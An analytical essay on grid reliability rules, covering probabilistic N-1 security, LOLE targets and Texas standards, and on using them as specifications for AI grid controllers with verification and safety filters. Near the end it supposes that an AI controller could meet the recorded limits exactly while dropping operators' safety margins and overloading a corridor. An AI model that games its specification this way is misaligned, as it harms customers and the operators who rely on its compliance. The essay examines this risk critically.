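The strongest argument for using probabilities is that failure rates vary over time, which averages obscure. Suppose half of line failures happen during 100 stormy hours a year and each blackout lasts one hour. The expected damage is then $18,000 an hour in storms and $208 an hour at other times. Corrective security costs $17.5 million if bought all year and prevents $3.6 million of expected damage. Buying it only during storms costs $200,000 and prevents half of that damage, or $1.8 million. This works only if the operator knows when storms are coming and the remedial action works during them.

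At the average failure rate, an hourly target of 99.9% would not rule out the insecure plan. The chance of a blackout in any given hour is only 0.023%, which means B would lose power about twice a year. Ruling the plan out would require a target of about 99.98% or higher. With weather-dependent rates, the chance of a blackout rises to 1% in a stormy hour, and the plan fails the 99.9% target.

The relaxation rule can also select an insecure plan when a safer one is available. Suppose B's stations can produce at most 60 MW, $A$ excludes any loss of load, and the hourly target is 99.99%. No plan can meet this target, because the loss of either line leaves B at least 20 MW short. Relaxation therefore discards both line failures. In Karangelos and Wehenkel's formulation, a discarded scenario disappears from the cost calculation as well as from the target. If the control-room version works the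 same way, the cheapest plan is the one with no security, which exposes all 180 MW to a blackout. The operator could instead have sent 130 MW from A and disconnected 20 MW of demand after a failure. A specification could avoid this problem by removing a contingency from the target but keeping it in the cost.

### What the pilot tests found

GARPUR's *Results from pilot testing using the quantification platform prototype* (2017) describes a one-year simulation, based on grid data from 2013, in which the French operator, RTE, compared four criteria on the south-eastern part of its grid. One required no security against failures, and another was strictly preventive N-1. The other two were probabilistic, one covering only N-1 contingencies and the other adding some double failures.

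The simulation had three stages. First, the operator took preventive measures based on a single day-ahead forecast. Next, about 100 samples represented ways the day might depart from the forecast, and the operator could take further preventive measures in each. Finally, the program simulated contingencies, with remedial actions that sometimes failed.

Preventive N-1 cost more than the probabilistic criterion, with very little difference in reliability. Including double failures could raise the cost further with little benefit. When RTE assumed higher failure rates, the probabilistic plans became more like the preventive ones, just as a storm makes the two-line grid worth securing.

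This is only modest evidence for the criterion itself. RTE had not implemented the reliability target or the discarding principle, and the simulation used the DC model, so it left out voltage. It also treated every failed remedial action as a blackout, which GARPUR considers too strong an assumption. The results depended heavily on how often those actions failed. Some of the saving over preventive N-1 may also have come from allowing corrective action, which operators can also take under N-1 without estimating any probabilities.

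Iceland's operator, Landsnet, tried the method in its control centre. Its software assessed a new snapshot of the grid every few minutes, using failure rates that depended on the weather, and displayed the risk to operators. GARPUR reports that the results agreed with the operators' experience and added useful information to the N-1 check. The test covered only assessment, which is much easier than choosing a plan. In assessment the plan is already fixed, and the software only has to simulate what might happen to it.

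The largest reported saving comes from planning. Statnett, the Norwegian operator, compared ways of expanding the grid around Stavanger after 2025, including a meshed network, with several routes to each place, and a cheaper radial one. According to Gjerde and colleagues, Statnett combined seasonal failure rates with a Norwegian cost model that values interruptions differently in towns and rural areas. The meshed grid was more reliable, but its extra construction cost far exceeded the expected cost of the interruptions it would prevent. Choosing the radial grid saved about 25%, or roughly €130 million.

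Statnett used its own software for this, so the case is better evidence for weighing interruptions against construction costs than for GARPUR's four-part criterion. It also raises a question of fairness, because many people share the saving while customers in one area get the less reliable supply. Gjerde and colleagues report a warning from the project's final conference that applying the method to its limits would mean cutting off the customers whose interruptions cost least.

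### VAFFEL and the probability of a line failure

A risk criterion needs a new failure probability for each line whenever the forecast changes. Statnett has developed a method called VAFFEL, short for the Norwegian for "warning before failure", and a working group of European operators chose it for their first tests. ENTSO-E describes four steps:

1. Calculate the average annual failure rate of all overhead lines at each voltage level.
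2. Adjust the rate for each line according to its own history.
3. Use past weather at each tower to draw a fragility curve for each segment of the line, showing how the probability of failure rises with the severity of the weather.
4. Apply the weather forecast to these curves to get the probability that at least one segment fails in a given hour.

The second step, a Bayesian adjustment, combines the average with the line's own record. Suppose the average is 0.5 failures a year and one line has failed ten times in ten years. If the average carries as much weight as ten years of observations, the adjusted rate is 0.75 a year. A line with a shorter record would stay closer to the average.

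If the segments fail independently once the weather is known, the last step is

$$p_{\text{line}} = 1 - \prod_j (1-p_j)$$

where $p_j$ is the probability for segment $j$. A line with 100 segments, each with a 0.01% chance of failing in the next hour, has about a 1% chance of failing.

VAFFEL does not yet account for wind direction or for where on a line past failures happened. It covers overhead lines but not cables, transformers or the equipment at the ends of lines. It gives probabilities for individual lines, and multiplying two of them would understate the chance of a double failure, because outages tend to happen together.

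### From a failure to its cost

The working group defines risk as probability multiplied by impact, and it has drafted a flowchart for calculating impact. Its first stage closely resembles the simulation European operators already use for evolving contingencies, and ends when no violations remain or a cascade has begun.

If the grid settles, the next step is to estimate how much energy customers would lose and what that would cost. Regional coordination centres could run the simulation, so that neighbouring operators do not get conflicting results. Each operator would estimate the lost energy in its own area, at least at first, because how long an interruption lasts depends on the operator's procedures for reconnecting equipment safely. These procedures vary greatly between operators, and in the two-line example the duration of the interruption reversed the decision.

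If the simulation shows a cascade, the draft sets the impact to a very high or infinite value. An infinite value would defeat the purpose of the method, because any nonzero probability multiplied by infinity is infinite, and the operator would have to prevent every cascade, however unlikely. That would be stricter than N-1, because it would apply to unlisted failures too. If the value is finite, its size determines how much the operator spends on preventing rare cascades. ENTSO-E had not settled at what point a simulation counts as cascading, or how long the calculation would take.

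### The data that operators had in 2023

Twenty-one operators answered ENTSO-E's 2023 survey. Nearly 43% recorded the weather at the time of a contingency, data that any method like VAFFEL needs. When assessing security, only 38% calculated the energy that customers would lose, and of those, 62.5% used ENTSO-E's common definitions. More than 80% were at least partly ready to report disturbances in a new standard format.

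Operators that were ready to supply data didn't always do so. Twenty-nine submitted disturbance records for 2021, but only 22 had submitted them for 2022 by the time of the report. Too many of the faults had no known cause, so nobody could tell whether weather was responsible. Data were also sparse between 100 and 150 kV, because many transmission operators do not own or supervise equipment in that range.

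Better records would still leave the frequency of the rarest failures uncertain. For example, the double failure from A to B would cause $18 million in damage. With a discarding threshold of $50 an hour, the operator may discard it if it happens less than once in about 41 years. The operator would need about 123 years of the lines' own history without a double failure to show this with 95% confidence. Pooling the records of 13 similar pairs of lines would reduce this to less than ten years, but somebody has to judge which pairs are similar enough.

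Some operators are going ahead with the data they have. *Risk-based probabilistic System Security Assessment* (Raoofsheibani, Berti, Iannucci and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that the Swiss grid operator, Swissgrid, plans to use from outage planning through to real time. Failure rates are estimated from six years of failure and maintenance data, and the rates for lines are adjusted by length and region. The method simulates cascading failures under many combinations of generation and demand, then scores the results for overloads, abnormal voltages, lost supply and other problems. The overall risk is displayed as a traffic light.

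They tested it on a real case in which Swissgrid had approved planned outages based on one forecast, then had to cancel them because of congestion the forecast had not revealed. The new method would have flagged the problem in advance. This result may be only partly due to the use of probabilities, because an ordinary N-1 check run on many forecasts instead of one might also have found the congestion. The method also requires someone to decide how many overloads are as bad as a megawatt of lost supply, because the risk score is a weighted sum.

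### A complement to N-1

ACER requires Europe's operators to propose a common method for probabilistic risk assessment by 31 December 2027. Once regulators approve it, the method will become an annex to the rules that already govern contingency lists. It must cover the probability and impact of exceptional contingencies, such as the loss of two circuits on the same towers. ENTSO-E expects operators to start using the method only after 2027.

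Operators must publish a progress report every two years. Between the second and third reports, they began testing the method on models of real grids. The minutes of ENTSO-E's *85th System Operations Committee Meeting* (2025) record a request in April 2025 for network models and for people experienced in using them. ACER had also asked for a workshop with the European Commission and national regulators to agree on the direction of the work. When the third report followed in December 2025, ENTSO-E announced advances in data collection, impact assessment and tests of the probability calculations, but still described the method as complementary to N-1.

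"Complementary" could mean at least two different things in a formal specification. If $\rho(u)$ is the calculated risk of a plan and $\rho_{\max}$ the highest acceptable risk, the rule might be

$$u \text{ satisfies N-1 \; and \; } \rho(u) \le \rho_{\max} \qquad \text{or} \qquad u \text{ satisfies N-1 \; or \; } \rho(u) \le \rho_{\max}$$

The first version can only add to the cost of N-1. In the two-line example, the operator would still pay $2,000 an hour for corrective security in calm weather, and most of the savings the GARPUR project aimed for would disappear. The second version would let the operator skip that expense whenever the risk was low, but a proof of compliance would no longer show that the grid could survive the loss of a line.

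ENTSO-E's 2023 report contains support for both versions. It says that the method should give operators additional information and not replace N-1, but also that a grid might count as secure even if a sufficiently unlikely contingency cut off customers. It was still undecided how operators would use the two results together, and some were reluctant to use probabilities at all because their local rules are deterministic. GARPUR's *A new approach to reliable and affordable electricity supply in Europe* (2017) recommends that operators start cautiously by calculating probabilities and risks for the N-1 contingencies they already check. This changes no decisions, but it would show them where their spending on security prevents the most damage.

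In 2023, European operators had not agreed on a value for $\rho_{\max}$, the acceptable level of risk for security, although planners have long had numerical targets for adequacy. ENTSO-E intends to use the first version of the method to measure the risk at which operators run their grids now, and hopes that this will help them agree on a common level. Those measurements will partly reflect the contingency lists, exemptions and local definitions of "acceptable" that each operator already uses. A machine could check a limit based on their average, but that limit would not show that customers are paying for the right amount of security.

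## Choosing the acceptable level of shortage: one day in ten years

Since about 1960, North American planners have aimed for demand to exceed available generation on no more than one day in ten years, on average. Planners disagree about what "one day" means, so the rule is harder to give to a machine than it looks. The number also seems to have become customary without anyone deriving it.

### Days, hours and megawatt-hours

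The original measure is the loss-of-load expectation, or LOLE, the expected number of days a year on which demand exceeds available capacity:

$$\text{LOLE} = \sum_{d=1}^{365} \Pr(G_d < D_d)$$

where $D_d$ is the peak demand on day $d$ and $G_d$ is the capacity available that day. Loss-of-load hours, or LOLH, is the same sum over the 8,760 hours of the year. Expected unserved energy, or EUE, also takes account of the size of each shortage:

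$$\text{EUE} = \sum_{h=1}^{8760} \mathrm{E}\left[\max(0,\ D_h - G_h)\right]$$

Suppose an isolated grid has three 100 MW generating units, each unavailable 5% of the time, and they fail independently. Demand peaks at 150 MW on 20 hot days and at 90 MW on the other 345. On a hot day the grid runs short if at least two units are out, which has a probability of 0.00725. On any other day it runs short only if all three are out, which has a probability of 0.000125. Therefore

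$$\text{LOLE} = 20 \times 0.00725 + 345 \times 0.000125 \approx 0.188$$

That is about one day in five years, so the grid fails the standard of 0.1 days a year, even though its capacity is twice its highest demand. Adding a fourth unit cuts LOLE to 0.012 days a year, or one day in 85 years.

Calculating LOLH and EUE requires the demand in every hour. Suppose demand is 150 MW for four hours of each hot day and 90 MW at all other times, and a failed unit stays out all day. With three units, LOLH is 1.67 hours a year and EUE is 128 MWh, or 0.016% of annual demand. The loss of all three units at once accounts for 24% of LOLE but 78% of EUE. EPRI's *Metrics Explainers* notes that energy measures are more sensitive to catastrophic shortages but can make frequent small ones look unimportant.

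These results depend on the units failing independently. If all four burned gas from one pipeline, and that pipeline froze for one day every five years, LOLE would rise to about 0.21 and the grid would again fail the one-in-ten criterion. FERC's *Planning Resource Adequacy Assessment Reliability Standard* (2011) approved a one-in-ten calculation for a region that covers all or part of 14 states. Planners there must consider such shared failures, but may leave them out if they document why.

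### Where the number came from

Billinton and Chu, in *Early History on the Application of Probability Methods*, searched decades of engineering papers for the origin of the one-day-in-ten-years criterion. They began with four papers from a 1947 conference in Chicago, none of which recommended it. Calabrese (1947), an engineer at Consolidated Edison in New York, presented the basic method in *Generating Reserve Capacity Determined by the Probability Method*. He illustrated it with daily shortage probabilities of 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001, but did not choose among them. At 365 days a year, these equal one day of shortage in about 2.7, 27 and 274 years.

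Seelye, another author, suggested that a shortage every 20, 30 or 50 years might be reasonable. Loane and Watchorn considered it acceptable to have a shortage on one day in 27 to 88 years, and implied that one day in 8.66 years was perhaps undesirable. All the authors thought the choice should depend on judgment and local conditions.

In 1950 Watchorn changed his mind and called one day in 8 to 10 years reasonable, using as his example the 8.66 years he had earlier considered undesirable. In 1951 he settled on one day in ten years, provided that planners evaluated every factor affecting capacity needs in the way he described. Billinton and Chu found no justification for the figure in any of these papers. In 1957 Watchorn said that it was fairly close to what an economic calculation would give, but he did not show the calculation. By 1960 he described it as generally accepted, while suggesting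 that the possible savings "might warrant a break from this tradition".

Other engineers used one day in 7 years or one in 14.6 during the 1950s, and some counted only about 250 working days in a year. Carden, Wintermantel and Pfeifenberger (2011), in *The Economics of Resource Adequacy Planning*, trace references to one-in-ten back to Calabrese. But Calabrese's 1950 paper suggested one day in 50 years, after allowing for voltage reductions. Watchorn recommended one in ten in his published comments on that paper. The only justification Carden and colleagues found in the literature was that customers were used to roughly this level of reliability.

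Watchorn's proviso still matters because a more thorough study of the same grid can produce a different LOLE. Suppose planners of the four-unit grid add a 10% chance that demand on hot days will reach 210 MW instead of 150 MW. LOLE more than triples, from 0.012 to 0.039. A target taken from studies that ignored forecast errors therefore becomes stricter when planners include those errors.

### One event, one day or 24 hours

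Planners interpret one-in-ten as one shortage event, one day with a shortage, or 24 hours of shortage in ten years. The requirement in FERC's order refers to one day in ten years, but a footnote equates this with one event in ten years.

A three-day shortage counts as one event but three days, while separate morning and evening shortages on the same day count as two events but one day. EPRI ranks the event interpretation as the strictest of the three, which is correct only where repeated shortages within a day are more common than shortages lasting several days.

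Converting days to hours makes a bigger difference. WECC's *ODITY Threshold Interpretations* (2022), which uses "ODITY" for "one day in ten years", equates the standard with 24 hours in ten years, or 2.4 hours a year. *Clarifying the Interpretation and Use of the LOLE Resource Adequacy Metric* (Stephen, Tindemans and colleagues, 2021), a paper for an IEEE working group, explains why this is a weaker standard. A grid with one-hour shortages on 24 different days in ten years would meet the hourly target but have 24 times as many days with shortages as the original standard allows.

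An exact conversion is generally impossible without knowing how the hours of shortage fall across days. All that follows from the definitions is

$$\text{LOLE} \le \text{LOLH} \le 24 \times \text{LOLE}$$

with LOLE in days. A proof that a grid meets 0.1 days a year therefore also proves that it meets 2.4 hours a year, but the reverse does not hold. In a presentation with the same title, Tindemans, Stephen and Figueroa Acevedo (2021) compare this to rain. A place with ten rainy days in a century expects a tenth of a rainy day a year, but that does not mean 2.4 hours of rain, because a day counts once whether it rains for one hour or 12.

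WECC's own assessments apply a limit to each hour separately. The document says that supply must meet demand 99.8% of the time, but also that the risk of a shortage must not exceed 0.02%, which is ten times stricter. Since 2.4 hours is 0.027% of a year, 99.8% is probably a misprint for 99.98%. The table applies both versions to the example, along with Australia's limit on unserved energy.

| Limit | Three units | Four units |
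|---|---|---|
| 0.1 days a year | 0.188, fails | 0.012, passes |
| 2.4 hours a year | 1.67, passes | 0.09, passes |
| 0.2% risk in any hour | 0.725%, fails | 0.048%, passes |
| 0.02% risk in any hour | 0.725%, fails | 0.048%, fails |
| 0.002% of annual demand unserved | 0.016%, fails | 0.0009%, passes |

The three-unit grid passes only the annual hourly limit, and the apparent misprint would decide whether four units are enough under WECC's test.

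On a large grid the difference is expensive but has little effect on customers' outages. Carden and colleagues simulated a grid with a peak demand of 36,000 MW. They found that it needed a reserve margin (spare capacity as a share of expected peak demand) of 14.5% to meet 0.1 events a year, but only 10% to meet 2.4 hours a year, a gap of about 1,600 MW of generation. They estimate that such shortages would leave the average customer without power for about one minute a year under the event interpretation and seven under the hourly one, compared with about 150 minutes from faults on local distribution networks.

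Planners also disagree about when a shortage begins. Some models record one as soon as the operator cannot maintain its full reserves, others only when it disconnects customers. The Brattle Group's *Report by Brattle Economists Reveals Significant Variations in Resource Adequacy Requirements*, a summary of a study for FERC, attributes differences of more than five percentage points in reserve margin to different definitions and accounting practices. According to Stephen and colleagues, even Britain's standard of three hours a year is ambiguous, because the studies behind it simulate half-hours. It could mean three hours that each contain some shortage, or six half-hours that do.

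The confusion has reached legal disputes. In a 2026 request for the US Department of Energy to reconsider an order, the Attorney General of Washington treats 0.1 events and 2.4 hours a year as alternative meanings of one-in-ten. The filing contrasts both with NERC's 2026 seasonal assessment, which can rate a region's risk as "elevated" when LOLH exceeds 0.1 hours across the season, a twenty-fourth of the 2.4-hour annual target. But in the simulation by Carden and colleagues, 0.1 events a year corresponded to about 0.3 hours, so NERC's threshold looks much less cautious when compared with the event-based target.

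### Deriving the target from costs

An economist would add capacity until the next megawatt cost more than the shortages it prevented. One extra megawatt saves about one megawatt-hour in each hour of shortage, so the best target is roughly

$$\text{LOLH}^* = \frac{\text{annual cost of one megawatt of new capacity}}{\text{value of lost load}}$$

If a megawatt of gas turbine capacity costs $100,000 a year and customers value lost load at $20,000 per megawatt-hour, the target is five hours of shortage a year. If 0.1 events a year means 0.3 hours, the same formula implies that customers value lost load at about $333,000 per megawatt-hour.

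On these numbers, the fourth unit in the example is a poor investment, although the one-day-in-ten-years criterion requires it. The unit costs $10 million a year and prevents about 121 megawatt-hours of shortage, valued at $2.4 million.

European standards use this reasoning. ACER's 2020 method derives a target in hours a year from the value of lost load and the cost of new entry (building new capacity). Stephen and colleagues point out that this loosely treats the number of hours with a shortage as the total duration of shortages, since an hour in which supply falls short for ten minutes still counts as a full hour.

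Australia's rules instead limit expected unserved energy in each region to 0.002% of annual demand, equivalent to the average customer losing about ten minutes of supply a year. This limit treats grids of different sizes more equally than a count of events does. Carden and colleagues find that a shortage typically affects about 1% of demand on a large grid and 5% on a small one. If each grid has one shortage of the same length in ten years, the average customer on the small grid loses about five times as much supply.

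A formula that counts only lost load may leave out most of the cost of scarcity. During California's energy crisis of 2000 and 2001, operators shed about 8,000 megawatt-hours of load. At $10,000 per megawatt-hour, that would be $80 million of damage, but estimates of the crisis's total cost are around $50 billion. Most of the rest came from buying power at very high prices.

For their 36,000 MW grid, Carden and colleagues added up the costs of unserved energy, emergency purchases from neighbours, running old and expensive generators, and keeping extra gas turbines. They simulated 112,000 years for each reserve margin, combining 40 years of weather records, seven possible errors in the demand forecast and 400 sets of random equipment failures. The average total cost was lowest at a margin of 12%, between the 10% and 14.5% that the two interpretations of one-in-ten had given. If they had counted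 only unserved energy and the cost of turbines, the optimum would have been 9%. Changing the value of lost load by $5,000 per megawatt-hour moved the optimum from 12% by only about half a percentage point.

These are costs to the grid's customers, not necessarily to society, because much of a very high emergency price is income for whoever sells the power. A regulator concerned with sellers as well as buyers would count less of that price as a cost and would probably choose a smaller margin.

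Brattle's later study for FERC found that the economically optimal reserve margin tends to be well below the one that one-in-ten requires, unless regulators also value protection from price spikes. It also found that total costs vary little over a wide range of margins. Billinton and Chu describe a similar result in Ontario, where planners compared margins from 18% to 38%. The planners chose from the more reliable end of the range where costs were nearly flat, because costs rise faster with too little capacity than with too much, and because their model left out some risks.

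### Texas adds size and duration

A limit on an average can still allow a severe shortage. A limit of 0.1 events a year, for example, allows one shortage in ten years whether it lasts three hours or three days. Belgium has dealt with this by adding a limit for bad years. According to EPRI, the Belgian grid operator, Elia, has used limits of three hours of shortage a year on average and 20 hours in a year at the 95th percentile.

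Texas adopted a standard with three parts in August 2024, under a state law called Senate Bill 3. ERCOT's *Trending Topic Reliability Standard* (2024) lists them:

- The average frequency of shortages must not exceed 0.1 events a year.
- No simulated shortage may be larger than the amount of load that the grid can safely rotate among customers, so that each group loses power for only part of the time.
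- Every simulated shortage must last less than 12 hours.

A program that applied the last two limits literally could get a different answer by simulating more years. In the four-unit grid, all the units fail on the same day about once in 438 years, and everyone then loses power for 24 hours. A 100-year simulation has about an 80% chance of including no such day, in which case the program would approve the grid, but a 10,000-year simulation would almost certainly include one, and the program would reject it.

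The Texas Administrative Code requires ERCOT to report the probability that a shortage exceeds each threshold. This probability is a better quantity to limit because more simulations only make the estimate more precise. The American Public Power Association, a trade group for publicly owned utilities, paraphrases the duration limit differently, saying an outage "must be expected to last less than 12 hours". If "expected" means the average, this wording would allow a few very long outages as long as most were short.

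TIEC, which represents large industrial customers in Texas, called the traditional frequency antiquated and warned that a standard with no economic basis would be "plucked out of thin air". Newell, Pfeifenberger and colleagues had estimated in *Brattle Economists Analyze Economically-Optimal Planning Reserve Margin for Texas Power Market* that the state's market would support more capacity than is economically optimal before counting the value of reducing risk, but substantially less than the traditional standard requires.

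### The case for keeping a convention

Ohio's utility regulator made similar objections in 2011. It told FERC that one-in-ten was outdated and that nobody had shown it balanced the cost of reserves against the value of avoiding shortages. FERC did not dispute that the criterion could be improved. It replied that the standard did not have to be the most efficient, and that a known criterion would make studies consistent, transparent and easy to understand. States could then add their own analysis of costs. FERC also said it was not making one-in-ten the only acceptable measure.

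This is a reasonable defence, as long as everyone interprets the convention the same way. The flat cost curves also support it, since an imperfect number may not cost customers much. NERC's argument is weaker. It says experience has shown that the criterion provides adequate capacity, but a criterion that made customers pay for far too much capacity would have an equally good record.

FERC could accept an imperfect number partly because the standard requires only calculation and documentation. US law does not allow NERC's reliability standards to require new power stations. A planner who correctly calculates the necessary margin and documents that the region will fall short of it has complied, so a proof of compliance would not show that the grid had enough generation.

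In the EU, ENTSO-E's *Proposed revision of the methodology for the European Resource Adequacy Assessment (ERAA)* (2025) keeps the link to ACER's cost-based method but restates each country's right to choose its level of supply security. It also adds parameters for fast-track approval of capacity mechanisms, which pay power stations and other resources to be available. The assumptions used to calculate a shortage can therefore affect whether a government may make those payments.

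In North America, demand is increasingly the uncertain input. Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance* reports that NERC found adequacy problems over the next ten years in 13 of the 23 areas it assessed, because of rising demand forecasts. ERCOT's record peak is 85.5 GW. Approved planning studies support 15.9 GW of new load, and projects totalling 51 GW more are under review and could connect by the end of 2028, though some may not be built. The new standard requires ERCOT to assess adequacy three years ahead, so someone must decide how many of those projects to count before a program can calculate whether Texas meets it.

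## Using the rules as the specification for an AI controller

Safeguarded AI, a programme funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), named grid balancing as a possible use for AI controllers with safety proofs.

### ARIA's proposal

Dalrymple (2025), in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, describes how this would work:

1. Grid experts, with help from AI, turn requirements such as a minimum voltage or a minimum number of minutes of backup power into equations.
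2. An AI system produces a controller for one particular grid, along with a proof that its actions keep those quantities within bounds.
3. A separate proof-checker verifies the proof before anyone deploys the controller.
4. Once the controller is running, monitoring software checks that the real grid still matches the model's assumptions.

One expected benefit is lower cost. Dalrymple says operators don't know in detail how close they are to a blackout, so they sensibly keep extra fossil-fuel plants ready even when renewable power is available. He says the British operator spends more than £3 billion a year on balancing.

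Choosing the right requirement matters as much as proving that the controller meets it. Dalrymple's essay opens with the Iberian blackout and gives a minimum voltage as an example of a requirement, but he wrote it before investigators established that high voltage caused the collapse. A controller that only had to keep voltage above a minimum could have met that requirement until the grid failed.

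### What happened to the grid work

In the original thesis, Dalrymple aimed to demonstrate, in simulation, a learned controller that had verified limits on risk and outperformed controllers without such limits. An organisation would then run such a system in production. In its call for applications, ARIA (2024) offered £5.4 million to about ten teams and planned a second phase worth £8.4 million.

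The programme changed direction in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so he saw less value in paying a team to develop the specialised machine learning. ARIA cancelled that £18 million part of the programme and put the money into tools for writing and checking proofs. His leading idea for a demonstration became a formally verified firewall, which could protect the internet connections of power grids and other systems. This would make a grid harder to hack but would not balance its supply and demand.

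ARIA then moved the applications work to cybersecurity as well and dropped the planned second phase for physical systems. First-phase projects continue to their scheduled end, and a few may receive extensions. Grid balancing is still on the list of possible demonstrations, but the eight projects ARIA has since funded, with £22 million, are all about software and hardware security.

Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, set out the new plan in May 2026. Ammann's revised thesis says finding a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable "may not be tractable". The thesis leaves open whether to run another call for applications in 2027, the programme's last year.

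SAGEflex, a first-phase project at the University of Oxford, concerns small devices such as home batteries and heat pumps. University of Oxford's *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding* promised rigorous safety specifications, a set of test problems and a software platform. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, the project's own page, lists two key outputs: a demonstration that AI data centres could help stabilise frequency by limiting the power of their processors, and a method for training many small controllers at once. The page doesn't describe either output as a safety specification or a proof.

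In *GradMAP*, Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn (2026) tested the training method on a standard model of a local distribution network with 123 buses. They trained 1,000 neural networks, each controlling one household's battery, heat pump or generator using only local measurements. During training, a full AC model calculates the voltages, and the program penalises any outside 95% to 105% of nominal. The table shows the highest voltage on each of the network's three phases on one test day.

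| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Cost that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without voltage penalties | 108.1% | 104.9% | 108.6% | $4,452 |
| Trained with voltage penalties | 105.8% | 105.5% | 106.0% | $4,724 |

The penalties removed most of the excess for a 6% increase in cost, but all three phases still exceeded the limit, including phase 2, which had been within it before. The limit on a battery's capacity always holds, because the battery stops charging when it is full, whatever the neural network outputs. Compliance with the voltage limit depends on how well the networks have learned it.

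### How to verify a neural network

Unlike a test, a verifier has to cover every point in a range of conditions. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how a widely used program does this. The engineer writes the requirement as a function $F$ that is positive whenever the controller is safe, and the program tries to prove

$$F(x) > 0 \quad \text{for every } x \in B$$

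where $B$ is a range of operating conditions. The program first calculates a simple lower bound on $F$ over the whole range. If the bound is positive, the proof is complete. If not, the program splits the range into smaller parts and tries again, because the bounds become tighter on smaller ranges.

Suppose a neural network chooses the transfer over the two lines from A to B, and the limit is 100 MW. For demand between 150 and 190 MW, the program might prove only that the transfer never exceeds 104 MW, which doesn't show whether it stays within the limit. After splitting the range at 170 MW, the program might find upper bounds of 97 and 99 MW, which together prove that it does. The program can also find a case that breaks the limit, or run out of time without an answer.

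*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* applies this program to networks that predict the cheapest operating plan. The proofs cover every case in which each load is between 60% and 100% of its nominal value. There are infinitely many such cases, so this is the kind of guarantee Dalrymple wanted. On a 57-bus grid, the verifier proved that the best network never predicts an overloaded line.

The paper reports verifying all operational constraints on grids of up to 793 buses, meaning that it calculates a guaranteed upper bound on each violation. That bound may be well above zero. Even on the 57-bus grid, the bound on voltage violations is 13% of nominal. The largest voltage violation in 5,000 test cases rounded to zero at two decimal places, so the true worst case lies between that value and 13%.

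The predicted state can also differ from the real one. The network predicts the voltage at every bus, and those voltages imply a demand at each bus that may differ from customers' actual demand. On the 793-bus grid, the implied real power matched individual demands to only about 85% on average. A proof that the predicted voltages are safe therefore does not cover the voltages that would occur if an operator followed the plan.

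These proofs apply only to the intact grid. Extending them to N-1 would be fairly straightforward in the DC model, where the verifier could add the outage distribution factors to $F$. It would be harder in the AC model, because each outage produces new voltages that the neural network does not predict. *Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation* (2025) comes closer to N-1 by applying similar bounding methods to the security-constrained problem itself. It computes certified bounds on the best solution and identifies cases with no acceptable one, but it uses the DC model and does not verify a learned controller.

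Stability is harder still. A common method is to find a Lyapunov function $V$, which is zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step:

$$V(x_{t+1}) < V(x_t)$$

If such a function exists, the grid must settle. Ammann suggests having a neural network learn a candidate for $V$ and a verifier check it. But Han, Xu and Zhang (2025) point out in *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* that earlier learned versions become invalid if the grid's layout changes at all. Every line outage changes the layout, so N-1 would need a separate function for each contingency. Their alternative learns functions that apply to many layouts, but its training scheme allows them to be checked by sampling instead of proof.

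The table compares the main results, including the learned solver for preventive N-1 from the earlier discussion of computation.

| Work | Grid and model | Outages | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* | 57 buses, AC | None | Proof | No predicted line overloads; voltage violations of at most 13% of nominal |
| *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* | 793 buses, AC | None | Proof | Voltage violations of at most 35% of nominal |
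| *Loop-OPF* | 300 buses, no voltages | 32 lines | 2,000 tests | All plans within limits |
| *GradMAP* | 123 buses, three-phase AC | None | Tests | Voltage up to 1% of nominal above the limit on one day |

None of these results proves that a learned controller satisfies N-1 in the AC model.

### Filtering the controller's actions

An operator could avoid verifying the neural network by checking each action before it takes effect. If $\pi(s)$ is the plan that the controller proposes in state $s$, a safety filter replaces it with the nearest plan that passes:

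$$\min_u \ \lVert u - \pi(s) \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(s,u,c) \in L \ \text{ for every } c \in C$$

If the controller proposed sending 112 MW over the two lines under preventive N-1, the filter would reduce the transfer to 100 MW. The guarantee then comes from the filter. But finding the nearest secure plan involves the same constraints as SCOPF, so a filter can be almost as slow as the solver that the neural network was meant to replace. A filter that only accepts or rejects plans takes less computation, but it needs a fallback plan that is secure in the current state.

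For small devices, the network company can calculate the permitted range in advance. *Coordinated Dynamic Operating Envelopes for Network-Admissible Flexibility at the Grid Edge* (Jalilian, Deka and colleagues, 2026) constructs limits on how much power customers may draw or supply. Any combination within those limits should keep voltages and line flows acceptable, as long as forecast errors stay within set bounds. The paper tests the method on two European low-voltage networks, the larger with 3,589 buses. A learned controller could choose any power level within its limits. These limits protect the intact local network but do not cover the loss of a transmission line.

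Learned controllers need filters because they still have trouble with hard limits. In *MARL2Grid-TR*, Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues (2026) tested groups of learning agents that switch lines and adjust generation. They found that current methods struggle under realistic conditions, which include hard limits.

### Are the rules ready?

Starting with the existing rules has practical advantages. They are public, many contain numbers, and regulators can penalise companies that break them. Market software already enforces line limits after listed outages, so giving an AI controller the same constraints would replace one optimiser with another. Waiting for a perfect specification would also leave grids running under the existing rules, with the same defects.

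One argument against using the rules as a specification is that engineers chose the numbers in them with a particular way of running the grid in mind, which often includes extra caution that no rule requires. If an AI controller removed this caution to save money, it could make the grid less safe without breaking any rule.

When operators leave a line partly empty, Dalrymple sees a cost that better information could reduce, while a sceptic sees protection against whatever the rules omit. Who is right depends on when operators leave this capacity unused and how much of it existing software has already taken up. Where a market optimiser routinely fills lines to their limits, an AI optimiser would change little. Replacing the operators who adjust those limits by hand would be more dangerous.

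Operators' unwritten caution also protects against errors in the limits. Suppose the database gives two corridors a limit of 200 MW each, but the true limits are 190 and 210 MW. An operator who stays 10% below the recorded limits sends 180 MW through each, which is safe. A controller that sends 200 MW through each overloads the first corridor, even though it has a valid proof that it complies with the recorded limits.

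### A controller that meets N-1 exactly

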